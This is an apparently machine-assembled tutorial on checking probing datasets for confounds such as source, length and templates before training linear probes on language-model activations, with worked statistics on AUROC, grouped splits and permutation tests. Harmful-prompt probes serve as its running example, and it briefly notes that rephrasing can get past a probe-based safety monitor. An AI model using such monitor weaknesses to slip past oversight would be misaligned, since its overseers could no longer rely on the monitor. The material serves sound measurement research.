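# Auditing a probing dataset for residual confounds before fitting probes

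## What a confound in a probing dataset is

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether a statement is true. Its examples come from a probing dataset, which is a set of labeled texts. A confound is another property of those texts, such as their length or source, that also predicts the label. If the dataset contains a confound, a probe can score well without learning anything about harm or truth, and it may then fail on texts from other sources. Auditing the dataset means looking for confounds in the texts and labels themselves before fitting a probe.

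### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. These numbers are called activations, and many papers call the vector a hidden state. A probe usually needs one vector per text, so researchers either pick one token's vector or combine several. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens of each prompt, which gave 4,096 numbers per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-32B. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly used the last token's vector at the last layer, since it draws on all the tokens before it.

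A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset: score = w · x + b, where x is the activation vector. The probe labels an input "harmful" if the score is above zero and "benign" if it is below. Training sets only w and b, while the language model stays frozen. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train the probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that sorted unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

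That figure is a held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. Many papers also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and two benign ones score 0.5 and −1.0. The harmful prompt has the higher score in five of the six harmful–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the choice of cut-off, and an imbalanced dataset does not inflate it. If 90% of the prompts are benign, a classifier that labels every prompt benign has 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5.

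Both numbers depend on where the test examples come from. A random slice of the original dataset gives an in-distribution test, because it has the same sources, formatting and quirks as the training data. Test texts from another source, format or construction are out of distribution. Because a random slice also contains the confound, held-out accuracy on it can expose a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the wrong property.

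### Nuisance variables, confounds and residual confounds

Someone building a probe for harmful prompts might copy 500 harmful prompts from one public collection and 500 benign prompts from another. Harmfulness is the concept the label is supposed to capture. Everything else about a prompt, including its length, punctuation, opening words and source collection, is a nuisance variable.

Most nuisance variables do no damage, but one that predicts the label is a confound. Suppose the harmful collection consists of questions ("How do I ...?") and the benign one of instructions ("Give three tips for staying healthy"). The question mark then predicts the label, so it is a confound. The source collection is a worse confound because it matches the label exactly. All the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the benign prompts from the other, so no text in the dataset can distinguish source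 from harmfulness. Whether a variable is a confound depends on the dataset. If the same questions and instructions were mixed evenly across both classes, the question mark would still be a nuisance variable, but it would no longer predict the label.

The example is invented, but the design is common. Wang and colleagues followed earlier work in combining one malicious collection with one benign collection and holding out 20% for testing. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on the held-out part, but accuracy collapsed on collections absent from the training data. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) compares ten prompts for each of 55 kinds of harm, all from a collection called CategoricalHarmfulQA, with ten prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and reports high held-out accuracy and AUROC. Those probes may have found directions for harm,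 but the same scores could also come from other differences between the two collections. Vocabulary alone might be enough, since Tsatsos notes that on most harmful-request datasets a classifier given only the text does almost as well as a probe.

Dataset builders know about confounds and try to remove them. Our imaginary builder might strip all the punctuation and trim the prompts to equal length, but the harmful prompts would still begin with "How". A confound that remains after balancing, pairing or cleaning is called a residual confound. These are harder to find because the obvious candidates are gone and the dataset looks clean.

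Better-designed datasets have fewer residual confounds. XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos trained on, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts and deliberately puts the same alarming words in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The word "kill" therefore doesn't reveal the label, but "person" might. It is hard to say whether "person" is part of the concept or a nuisance, because having a person as the target is what makes the second prompt harmful. Still, a classifier that has learned only that "person" means harmful will misclassify "How can I thank a person?"

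*What are They Thinking?* (2026) instead generates all the examples for a concept with the same language model and prompt, to keep the labels from leaking by accident. This removes the source as a cue, but the two classes may still differ in length, and the generator may still use a stock phrase whenever the concept is present.

### Why a probe takes up a confound

Activations contain the surface form of the text as well as its meaning. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at a layer. Given the tokens recovered so far, the algorithm tries candidates for the next one until the resulting hidden state matches. *Recovering Input Text from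 Hidden States* (2026) adds that the proof holds under certain conditions, that the older model GPT-2 meets all of them, and that the remaining difficulty is computational efficiency. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls stored hidden states a "functionally lossless copy of the user's input".

So the activations contain the information needed to recover the question mark. Injectivity doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover it, though, because the recovery algorithm searches through candidate tokens, while a linear probe can only take a weighted sum. Still, trained classifiers can detect many formal properties. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews studies that decoded parts of speech, syntactic chunks and grammatical dependencies from activations, and a question mark should not be harder to decode than these.

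The training loss depends only on the probe's scores and the labels, so if question marks separate the classes, a weight on them lowers the loss just as well as a weight on harm. More generally, Millière points out that probes may learn from irrelevant correlations because they are trained with explicit supervision.

If the activations contain a clean signal for harm that classifies every example correctly, one might still hope that training would put no weight on a confound such as punctuation.

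*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that it can happen anyway. The paper studies methods that use a probe to find a concept in a model's representation and then delete it. Its proof assumes the case most favourable to the probe, in which the concept and the nuisance sit in separate coordinates of a frozen representation and the concept alone separates the two classes perfectly. The probe is trained for maximum margin, which means that among all the boundaries that separate the classes, it takes the one farthest from its nearest example. Four made-up texts are enough to show the result.

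| Text | Concept coordinate | Nuisance coordinate | Distance to boundary, concept only | Distance to boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Harmful B | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Benign C | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Benign D | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the concept coordinate and a probe that weights the concept and nuisance coordinates equally both classify all four texts correctly. The texts nearest the concept-only probe's decision boundary, A and C, are at distance 1 from it. The text nearest the equal-weights probe's boundary is at distance 1.41 (for A, that is (1 + 1)/√2). Maximum-margin training therefore produces equal weights, even though they don't improve accuracy. Given a new benign text with a concept coordinate of −1 and a nuisance coordinate of 2, the concept-only probe classifies it correctly, but the equal-weights probe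 flags it as harmful.

The nuisance in this table agrees with the label on A and C and disagrees on B and D, so it has no overall correlation with the label and, by the definition above, is not a confound of the dataset. It still gets weight because it helps on the two borderline texts. This matches the condition in the lemma of Kumar and colleagues, which requires only that the nuisance separate the classes among the examples nearest to the concept-only boundary. An audit that checks correlations one variable at a time would miss this nuisance.

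The lemma assumes that concept and nuisance occupy separate coordinates, which isn't true of real activations. It also applies less directly to some probes than others. Wang and colleagues used support vector machines, which maximise the margin by design, while Tsatsos used logistic regression. On separable data and under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution, but only with unlimited training, and the usual penalty on large weights prevents it from reaching that solution. The lemma shows that a probe can use an unnecessary cue, but experiments are needed to measure how much weight the cue gets in practice.

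In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to recognise when the second sentence contradicts the first. They used only pairs without negation words such as "nobody" or "never", so that the representation would not come to contain negation. Then they froze the representation and trained a probe to detect negation. In the probe's training data they varied the correlation between negation and contradiction, measured as the share of examples on which the two labels agree (0.5 is no correlation, 1 is complete agreement). At 0.5 the probe was right about 50% of the time, as it should be if the representation did not encode negation. Its accuracy rose with the correlation because it was detecting contradiction, but anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the representation encoded negation. The same thing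 happened on synthetic sentences where the concept was sentence length.

In a further setting the concept really was in the representation. There the probe reached about 94.5% with no correlation and climbed higher as the correlation grew. To see where the gain came from, the researchers looked at the examples on which the two labels disagree, and compared the probe's accuracy there with that of a clean probe, one trained on data where the nuisance never varies:

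spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of the clean probe|

If a probe scores 60% where a clean probe scores 90%, its spuriousness is 0.33. Measured spuriousness rose with the correlation in every setting. The models tested, RoBERTa and sums of fixed word vectors, were small by current standards, but the problem comes from how the probe trains, which a bigger language model doesn't change.

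### What an audit leaves open

A data audit uses only texts and labels, so a flag (a finding that a nuisance variable predicts the label above chance) is a fact only about the dataset.

A flag does not show that the model lacks the concept. A model might represent harm well even if question marks also predict the label in the dataset used to probe it. A clean audit is no evidence that the model has the concept, either. Even a successful probe on clean data does not show that the model uses the concept, because, as Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*, a model need not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Testing whether it does requires interventions on the activations.

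A flag also doesn't settle whether a given probe will use the cue. That depends on the layer, the penalty on the weights and, judging by the lemma, probably on which examples lie near the boundary. Finding out requires fitting and testing the probe, not just reading through the dataset. Although XSTest treats alarming words carefully, Tsatsos found that probes trained on it flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in another benchmark.

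Some cues still predict the label in later data. If the people who send harmful requests to a deployed model really do write terse questions, a probe that relies on terse questions will keep working until they stop. This offers little reassurance for a safety monitor, because a user who wants to get past it can rephrase, but it might be fine for a study of archived text. Whether a cue will hold cannot be determined from the current dataset, because it depends on texts that nobody has collected yet.

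### Why the audit comes before fitting

One reason to audit the dataset before fitting probes is that the audit is quick. Counting words in a thousand prompts takes seconds on a laptop and needs no access to the model. Collecting activations requires running the model on every prompt, often with a sweep over all its layers. Tsatsos had to compress the 32-billion-parameter models to 4 bits per weight to fit them in memory. Fixing a confound takes another afternoon of collecting benign prompts, and if researchers find it only after fitting the probes, they also have to recollect the activations and refit the probes.

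The better reason to audit before fitting probes is that nobody has seen a probe score yet. Garg argues that a raw score has no fixed meaning until one knows the floor, which is how much simple inputs already predict. He chooses those inputs based on the scientific question, independently of the probe's results. A researcher who already has a probe at 0.95 and then discovers that a word-count classifier reaches 0.93 can avoid the problem by dropping word pairs from the classifier, trying another split, or deciding that vocabulary was part of the concept of harm all along. That last argument might be right, but it is much more convincing if the researcher wrote it down before seeing the probe's score.

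## Preparing the audit: variables, splits and chance levels

An audit starts with a table that has one row per text. One column holds the label, and the others hold what the researcher can find out about the text's source and how the language model will process it. It is best to fill these columns before pooling and shuffling the texts, because afterwards nobody may remember which collection or template a prompt came from.

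### Nuisance variables to record

| Variable | What goes in the column |
|---|---|
| Source | Name of the collection, plus an identifier for the document, author or original text |
| Template | Identifier of the sentence frame, with the filler words in columns of their own |
| Generating model | Model, version and prompt, or "human" |
| Topic | A category from the source, or one that a person assigns without seeing the label |
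| Length | Characters, words, and tokens as the probed model counts them |
| Polarity | Whether the statement contains a negation |
| Format | Plain text or chat template, special tokens, line breaks, any truncation |
| System prompt | The exact wording |
| Read-out position | Which tokens supply the activations, and what those tokens are |
| Log-probability | The log-probability that the probed model gives the text, in total and per token |

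Length is the easiest of these to record, and it can predict the label better than chance. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes code, whether the code will be correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.881, and a classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657. Cutting all texts to the same length removes this cue but loses data. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell human-written German texts from AI-generated ones. He cut every chat message to its first 25 words and discarded any shorter ones.

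The entry for the generating model should include its prompt. Laubrock's AI-written messages came in three versions, from two models. For the first version, the model only had to sound natural. For the second, it also saw the human author's other messages as a style guide. The third was a revision based on students' feedback.

Nuisance variables also tend to be correlated with each other. In a later experiment, Laubrock scored news articles for formality and labelled the more formal half "AI", regardless of who had written them. That half contained more short texts, more articles on business and politics than on sport, and more output from one generator than from the other. A classifier could have used any of these properties to predict the labels, and it would be hard to tell which without a column for each one.

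A change in polarity can reverse a probe's ranking of true and false statements. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 (converted from his sensitivity scores). It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth of a statement only when the statement isn't negated.

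The read-out position matters because the vector for a final question mark may differ from the vector for a final full stop, regardless of the text's content. If every prompt ends with the same fixed words, the last token is at least the same in both classes.

Log-probability is the only column that requires running the model. True statements may be more predictable than false ones, so a "truth" probe might be detecting predictability instead. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) therefore used each sentence's probability as a baseline for its grammaticality probe. Total log-probability falls as a text gets longer, so the table should also include the per-token average.

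### Choosing the split unit

Most checks in an audit involve training a small classifier, often one that only counts words, and testing it on texts it has not seen. With a few hundred texts, researchers usually use cross-validation. They divide the dataset into, say, five folds, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every text has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. If they assign texts to folds at random, copies of the same text end up in both the training folds and the test fold.

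Overlap between training and test data can affect most of the test set. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that in two collections of purchase records, about 61% of test rows after a random shuffle had wording that already appeared in the training rows, because organisations keep buying the same things. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports that on one time-series dataset of traffic, a classifier was right on every test item that had an exact copy in the training set and on 68% of the others.

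Activations can also be duplicated. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) included a control in which a probe had to distinguish two models fine-tuned on random splits of unrelated data. The probe should have performed at chance, but its AUROC was close to 1.0. Some activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical, and the random split had placed copies in different folds.

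Shared templates cause the same problem without any exact copies. Suppose a dataset has 20 templates with 50 prompts each, and every template has only one label. For example, "What is the best way to hide a ...?" is always harmful. With five random folds, a word-count classifier trains on about 40 prompts from each template, so it can predict the label of a held-out prompt just by recognising its template. Holding out whole templates forces it to rely on words that several templates of the same class share, which are the cues a probe might carry over to new prompts.

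The remedy is grouped cross-validation, which assigns whole groups of related texts to folds. The group is the split unit. For authorship attribution in Romanian, *CHiPS* (2026) gives each source text a group identifier, lets every fragment inherit it, and requires that

G_train ∩ G_val = G_train ∩ G_test = G_val ∩ G_test = ∅,

where each G is the set of groups in that part of the data. Any tuning of the classifier also has to respect the groups. The scikit-learn library has a ready-made routine, StratifiedGroupKFold, which keeps groups together and the class shares roughly equal across folds.

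Random splits inflate some classifiers' scores more than others. When *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026) switched from random folds to folds grouped by document, logistic regression lost 15 percentage points and a tree-based classifier lost 37. The ranking of methods can also change. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared two ways of detecting a model's hallucinations in questions about scientists. On Mistral's activations with random splits, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.867 and a perturbation method reached 0.846. When all questions about the same person were kept on the same side of the split, the neural network fell to 0.681 and the perturbation method only to 0.824. An audit that compares a text baseline with a probe should therefore use the same grouped folds for both, as Laubrock's study did.

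Sometimes grouping makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probed for errors in reasoning traces, grouped and ungrouped AUROCs agreed to within 0.003. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found that random folds inflated AUROC by at most 0.011. Their probes predict demographic attributes from sentences in which every context appears with both labels, so recognising the context doesn't help. Hai and Li still recommend measuring the difference between grouped and random folds as a quick leakage test.

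The right unit to hold out is usually the largest set of texts that share an origin. Laubrock grouped each human original with every AI text derived from it. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) grouped by author, which kept all of an author's human texts and their AI counterparts together. When the right level is unclear, one can run both. Holding out whole authors barely changed Laubrock's word-count baseline on the chat messages (a sensitivity of 1.79, against 1.73 with single originals held out).

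When each class comes from its own collection, the collection can't be the split unit, because holding one out removes an entire class from training. The split unit then has to be smaller, such as the template, and the source collection remains a confound.

### When a pair straddles the split

The copies in those examples share a label, but in a dataset of minimal pairs, which differ in a word or two, the near-copies have opposite labels, so the error is in the opposite direction.

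In some datasets, every city appears in one true and one false statement, such as "Bokaro is in India" and "Bokaro is in Peru". If each country also appears equally often in true and false statements, a word-count classifier should score 50%. But when the true Bokaro statement is in the training folds and the false one is in the test fold, "Bokaro" appears in training only in a true statement. The classifier therefore gives the word a positive weight and labels the test statement true. It makes the reverse mistake when the false statement is in the training folds.

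With five random folds, a test statement's partner is in the training data about 80% of the time. An idealised word counter misclassifies all of these statements and guesses on the remaining 20%, for an accuracy of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Its AUROC is about 0.02. If both statements in a pair are kept in the same fold, the city in a test statement never appears in the training data, and accuracy returns to 50%.

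A bad split can hide a real confound. If the confound would lift a text baseline to 65% accuracy but the split pulls it back to 50%, the dataset will pass the audit despite the confound. This is more dangerous than an accuracy of 10%, which is obviously wrong.

Reporting conventions can also hide the problem. *The Model's Tell* (2026) reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for its shuffled-label control. This matters little there because the values are all close to 0.5, but the same convention would turn the 0.02 in the city example into 0.98, which would look like a strong confound.

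Scores can fall below chance even when pairs are not split. Laubrock kept his groups together, and his scores on negated statements were reversed because he applied a probe to a different kind of text.

### The Same Analysis Approach

Neuroscientists ran into this problem while training classifiers on brain scans. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) explains it with an experiment of four runs. Each run presents conditions A and B once, and their order alternates between runs. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the measurement is always 10 for the first trial of a run and 20 for the second.

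| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (reading 10) | A | A | B | B |
| Second trial (reading 20) | B | B | A | A |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test finds no difference between them, but a classifier tested on held-out runs has an accuracy of 0%. With run 1 held out, the three remaining A readings are 10, 20 and 20, with a mean of 16.7, and the B readings are 20, 10 and 10, with a mean of 13.3. The classifier learns that high readings mean A. In run 1, A has the low reading and B the high one, so it gets both wrong. The same happens in every other fold.

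The order is balanced across the whole experiment but not within each training set. Görgen and colleagues give the split between patients and their matched controls as another example of this mismatch, and minimal pairs of texts have the same structure. They also warn that the effect is usually milder in real data but can be large enough to hide a true effect.

A conventional control check would miss it. If reaction times also depend only on the order, a t-test on them shows no difference either. The researchers therefore propose running the planned analysis, with the same classifier and folds, on three other kinds of data.

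The first kind of input is the design variables. In the example, feeding the classifier the condition gives 100% accuracy, as it should, and feeding it the run number gives the expected 50%. The trial number gives 0%, which identifies it as the confound before any brain is scanned. The second kind is control data such as reaction times, which also give 0% here. The third is random noise, which should average 50% over many simulations.

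The same tests can show whether a repair works. Randomising the order in each run gives 50% on average, but any single experiment gives 0%, 75% or 100%. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives exactly 50% every time.

For a text audit, the design variables are the columns of the table, and the auditor can train the planned classifier to predict the label from each column. Running the classifier on noise is also worthwhile, because some faults come from the processing. Görgen and colleagues analysed a brain-imaging design with 12 left and 3 right button presses per run, and averaged the presses on each side before classification. When they ran this analysis on noise 10,000 times, 33% of the results were significant at the 5% level. An average of 12 readings varies less than an average of 3, and the linear classifier used this difference. With equal numbers of presses, the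 rate fell to 5.4%. Averaging activations over all the tokens of a text could have a similar effect if one class has longer texts, because their averages would vary less.

### Setting the chance level

Small test sets give unstable scores even when the folds are built correctly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) drew 20 random test sets of 18 items from the same data, and accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%. A baseline score of 0.56 may therefore reflect a confound or just luck.

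A permutation test measures how far luck can go. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole cross-validation, notes the score and repeats. For its paired tests, *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) swapped labels within pairs 10,000 times and computed

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + 10,000).

The number of shuffles limits how small p can get. With 20 shuffles it cannot go below 1/21, or 0.048.

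Shuffling labels within groups preserves the structure of the data, here one positive and one negative per pair. It also exposes a broken split. In the city example, the two Bokaro statements still have opposite labels after any swap, so the shuffled scores cluster around 10%, which shows that the pipeline's chance level isn't 50%. Shuffling across the whole dataset would break the link between partners and put the shuffled scores near 50%, which would make the 10% look like a finding. Laubrock shuffled within his source groups and got a mean AUROC of 0.50. If every text in a group has the same label, as in the template example, shuffling within groups changes nothing, and the researcher has to reassign labels to whole groups instead.

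The bootstrap gives an interval around the real score. It draws groups at random with replacement until it has as many groups as the original dataset, recomputes the AUROC from the scores of the texts in those groups, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single texts instead of groups would make the interval too narrow. For example, Laubrock's newspaper corpus has 103 segments from only 14 articles, so the amount of independent evidence is closer to 14.

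Before collecting any data, a formula can show roughly how many texts the audit needs. Rank the n test texts by score. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the ranks of the n₊ positives are a random draw from the numbers 1 to n, and their sum has variance n₊n₋(n + 1)/12. The AUROC is this sum minus a constant, divided by the n₊n₋ positive–negative pairs. Dividing the variance by (n₊n₋)² gives

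σ₀² = (n + 1) / (12 n₊n₋).

With balanced classes and n examples in total, n₊n₋ = n²/4, so σ₀² = (n + 1)/(3n²), or about 1/(3n). The standard error of a chance-level AUROC is therefore about 1/√(3n).

Suppose the researcher wants to detect an AUROC of 0.55. That may sound negligible, but a stock phrase that occurs in 10% of the harmful prompts and in none of the benign ones produces exactly this score by itself. A one-sided 5% test raises a flag when the AUROC exceeds 0.5 by more than 1.645 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (its power), the true value has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. So 0.05 must equal 2.486/√(3n), which gives

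n = 2.486² / (3 × 0.05²) ≈ 824.

Hai and Li urge researchers to treat every audit as a power analysis by deciding on the smallest effect that matters, calculating the sample size needed to detect it, and reporting a null result from a smaller sample as "underpowered". In their opening example, a bias probe scores 0.55 on 100 sentences. The standard error is 0.058, so the result is consistent with either no signal or a substantial one.

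The formula is exact for a fixed classifier and one held-out test set. It understates the spread for pooled cross-validation, which computes one AUROC from the scores of all the folds, because each text's score comes from a classifier trained on the labels of the other folds. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on noise and found that the true spread was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, so a nominal 5% test gave false alarms 7% to 11% of the time. They now multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which lowers the false-alarm rate to between 2% and 4% but increases the required sample size by a factor of 1.4², or 1.96.

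| AUROC to detect | Texts in one held-out test set | Texts with pooled cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 5,150 | 10,100 |
| 0.55 | 820 | 1,620 |
| 0.60 | 210 | 400 |
| 0.65 | 90 | 180 |

The figures assume balanced classes, 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, and are rounded to the nearest ten. Many probing datasets are too small for the upper rows. XSTest has 450 prompts, so a held-out fifth is 90 prompts, enough to detect an AUROC of 0.65. Pooled cross-validation over all 450 lowers the smallest detectable AUROC only to about 0.60, so the audit would probably miss the stock phrase.

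The factor of 1.4 comes from one protocol, logistic regression with five grouped folds, and may not suit another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports 0.515 ± 0.046 for a word-count classifier on 400 prompts, over twenty shuffles of the labels. If the ± is a standard deviation and the classes are about equal, the spread is 1.6 times σ₀. The formula also treats texts as independent, which grouped texts are not. It is good for planning, but the decision to raise a flag should be based on the permutation test.

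Computing an AUROC in each fold and averaging the results does not solve the problem. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) points out that this compares positives and negatives only when they share a fold (a fifth of all pairs if there are five folds), which adds noise from the split. Repeating the cross-validation with new random seeds does not create new evidence either. When Hai and Li treated five seeds as five independent samples, the false-alarm rate rose to between 22% and 37%.

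Finally, an audit runs many tests, which makes false alarms more likely. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%, and Hai and Li measured 83% to 95% for families of 24 uncorrected tests on noise. The usual Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but it also makes real confounds harder to detect. As a compromise, Görgen and colleagues suggest testing the few variables most likely to do damage at the full 5% and correcting only the long list of precautionary tests. For a probing dataset, the short list would probably include source, template and length, and the researcher has to choose it before seeing any results.

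## Predicting the label from metadata

Once the table is complete, the researcher can test whether its columns predict the label. Single columns are a sensible place to start, because the tests are simple and a positive result shows what to fix. But some confounds appear only in combinations of columns, so the audit also needs a classifier trained on all the columns together.

### Testing one column at a time

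Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a column X and the label Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over every combination of a column value and a label. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent. Under independence every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits. A balanced binary label has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a column that determines it completely has a mutual information of 1 bit.

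Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts from two sources.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 400 | 100 |
| Source B | 100 | 400 |

Half the texts come from each source and half have each label, so independence would put a quarter of the texts in each cell. The actual shares are 0.4 and 0.1, which gives

I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits.

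Guessing "positive" for source A and "negative" for source B is right 80% of the time, even though the mutual information between source and label is only 0.278 bits. When both the column and the label split evenly, as here, mutual information and accuracy a are related by I = 1 − h(a), where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). An accuracy of 60% corresponds to only 0.029 bits, 70% to 0.119 and 90% to 0.531. A researcher who dismisses anything below 0.05 bits would therefore ignore a column that predicts the label with 63% accuracy.

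Estimates from a finite table also tend to be too high. Suppose someone assigns the 1,000 texts to 50 topics at random. Each topic gets about 20 texts, and by luck some topics have 13 positives and others 7. The formula treats both kinds of imbalance as information, so they don't cancel out. For K column values, L labels and N texts, the average excess is roughly

(K − 1)(L − 1) / (2N) nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For two sources this is a negligible 0.0005 nats. For 50 topics it is 49/2,000 = 0.0245 nats, or 0.035 bits, as much as a genuine two-valued column with 61% accuracy. With only 200 texts the formula gives 0.18 bits, although it is less reliable when each topic has just four texts.

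The G-test checks whether an estimate is larger than chance would explain. Its statistic is G = 2N × I, where I is the estimate in nats. If the column and the label are independent, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (K − 1)(L − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and dividing the mean by 2N gives the bias formula above. In the two-source example, G is about 385, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84. With 50 topics the threshold rises to 66.3, so the estimate has to exceed 0.048 bits to be significant.

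The chi-squared approximation is poor when the expected count in some cells is below about five. For a two-by-two table, Fisher's exact test calculates the probabilities directly instead. Both tests assume that the texts are independent, so a dataset with shared templates or paired texts needs the grouped permutation test.

Significance depends on sample size as well as on the strength of the association. If a column predicts the label with 51% accuracy in 100,000 texts, G is about 40, which is highly significant but may not matter. Cramér's V measures strength on a scale from 0 to 1:

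V = √(χ² / (N × (min(K, L) − 1))), with χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

In the two-source example, every cell is 150 texts away from the expected 250. Each cell contributes 150²/250 = 90, so χ² is 360 and V is √0.36 = 0.6. The column with 51% accuracy has a V of 0.02. Like mutual information, V is biased upwards for columns with many values. Fifty topics assigned at random to 1,000 texts typically give a V of about √(49/1,000) = 0.22, so ranking columns by raw V may favour those with the most categories.

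For a continuous variable such as length, the AUROC needs no classifier, because the length can serve as the score. The Mann–Whitney statistic is the number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive text is longer, with ties counting as half. Dividing it by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC, so the Mann–Whitney test also tests whether the AUROC differs from 0.5. Since nothing has been trained, the standard error σ₀ applies without the extra factor for cross-validation. An AUROC of 0.3 here means that the positive texts tend to be shorter.

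A ranking can miss associations that change direction. If every harmful prompt has 20 to 30 words, while half the benign prompts are shorter and the other half are longer, length has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 even though it determines the label. Sorting the lengths into three bins and computing their mutual information with the label gives the full 1 bit.

Pooling sources can also hide differences between them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used length alone as a baseline for a probe that detects specious methodology. Length had an AUROC of 0.81 across three pooled domains, but it was at chance (0.49) in one domain and reached 0.94 in another, because the templates differed in length between the classes in only some domains. Running each test within each source, as well as on the whole dataset, takes little extra work.

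An experiment on Amazon reviews suggests testing every metadata column, including those with no plausible link to the concept. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes for negative sentiment and examined two nuisance variables. Negation words occurred in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, which gives about 0.085 bits of mutual information with the label. First-person words such as "I" and "my" occurred in 66% of the negative reviews and 68% of the positive ones, which gives practically 0 bits. Klein resampled the training reviews so that one nuisance or the other agreed with the label 90% of the time (0.531 bits), and then had a language model edit test reviews to change only that nuisance.

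In probes trained on the resampled reviews, changing the first-person wording typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap between the classes, and changing negation moved it by 5% to 6%. When the nuisance was uncorrelated with the label in training, the shift mostly disappeared. Some negation edits also changed the strength of the opinion, so the comparison between the two nuisances is rough. Still, the probes clearly learned an association that Klein created by resampling and that ordinary reviews don't have.

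### When only a combination predicts the label

Two columns can each have zero mutual information with the label and still determine it together. This can easily happen when someone tries to repair a dataset. Suppose a researcher has harmful questions and benign instructions from source A, and notices that the question mark predicts the label. To balance the dataset, she adds harmful instructions and benign questions from source B.

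| | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 250 harmful | 250 benign |
| Source B | 250 benign | 250 harmful |

Half the texts from each source are harmful, as are half the questions and half the instructions. Each cell of the source-by-label table holds 250 texts, so the mutual information between source and label is 0 bits. The same is true of format and label. But source and format together determine the label through an exclusive-or. A text is harmful if it either comes from source A or is an instruction, but not both, and is harmless otherwise.

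 With a column for questions in place of instructions, the harmful texts are those that have both properties or neither.

The chain rule for mutual information gives the joint value:

I(source, format; label) = I(source; label) + I(format; label | source) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

The second term is the information that format adds about the label once the source is known. Within each source, the presence or absence of a question mark determines the label, but the mapping in source B is the reverse of the one in source A.

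A linear classifier that sees only these two columns learns nothing useful, because neither column predicts the label on its own. A linear probe could still exploit the pattern, because a language model combines features nonlinearly and its activations may contain a direction for "question in the style of source A". The probe would only need to put weight on that direction.

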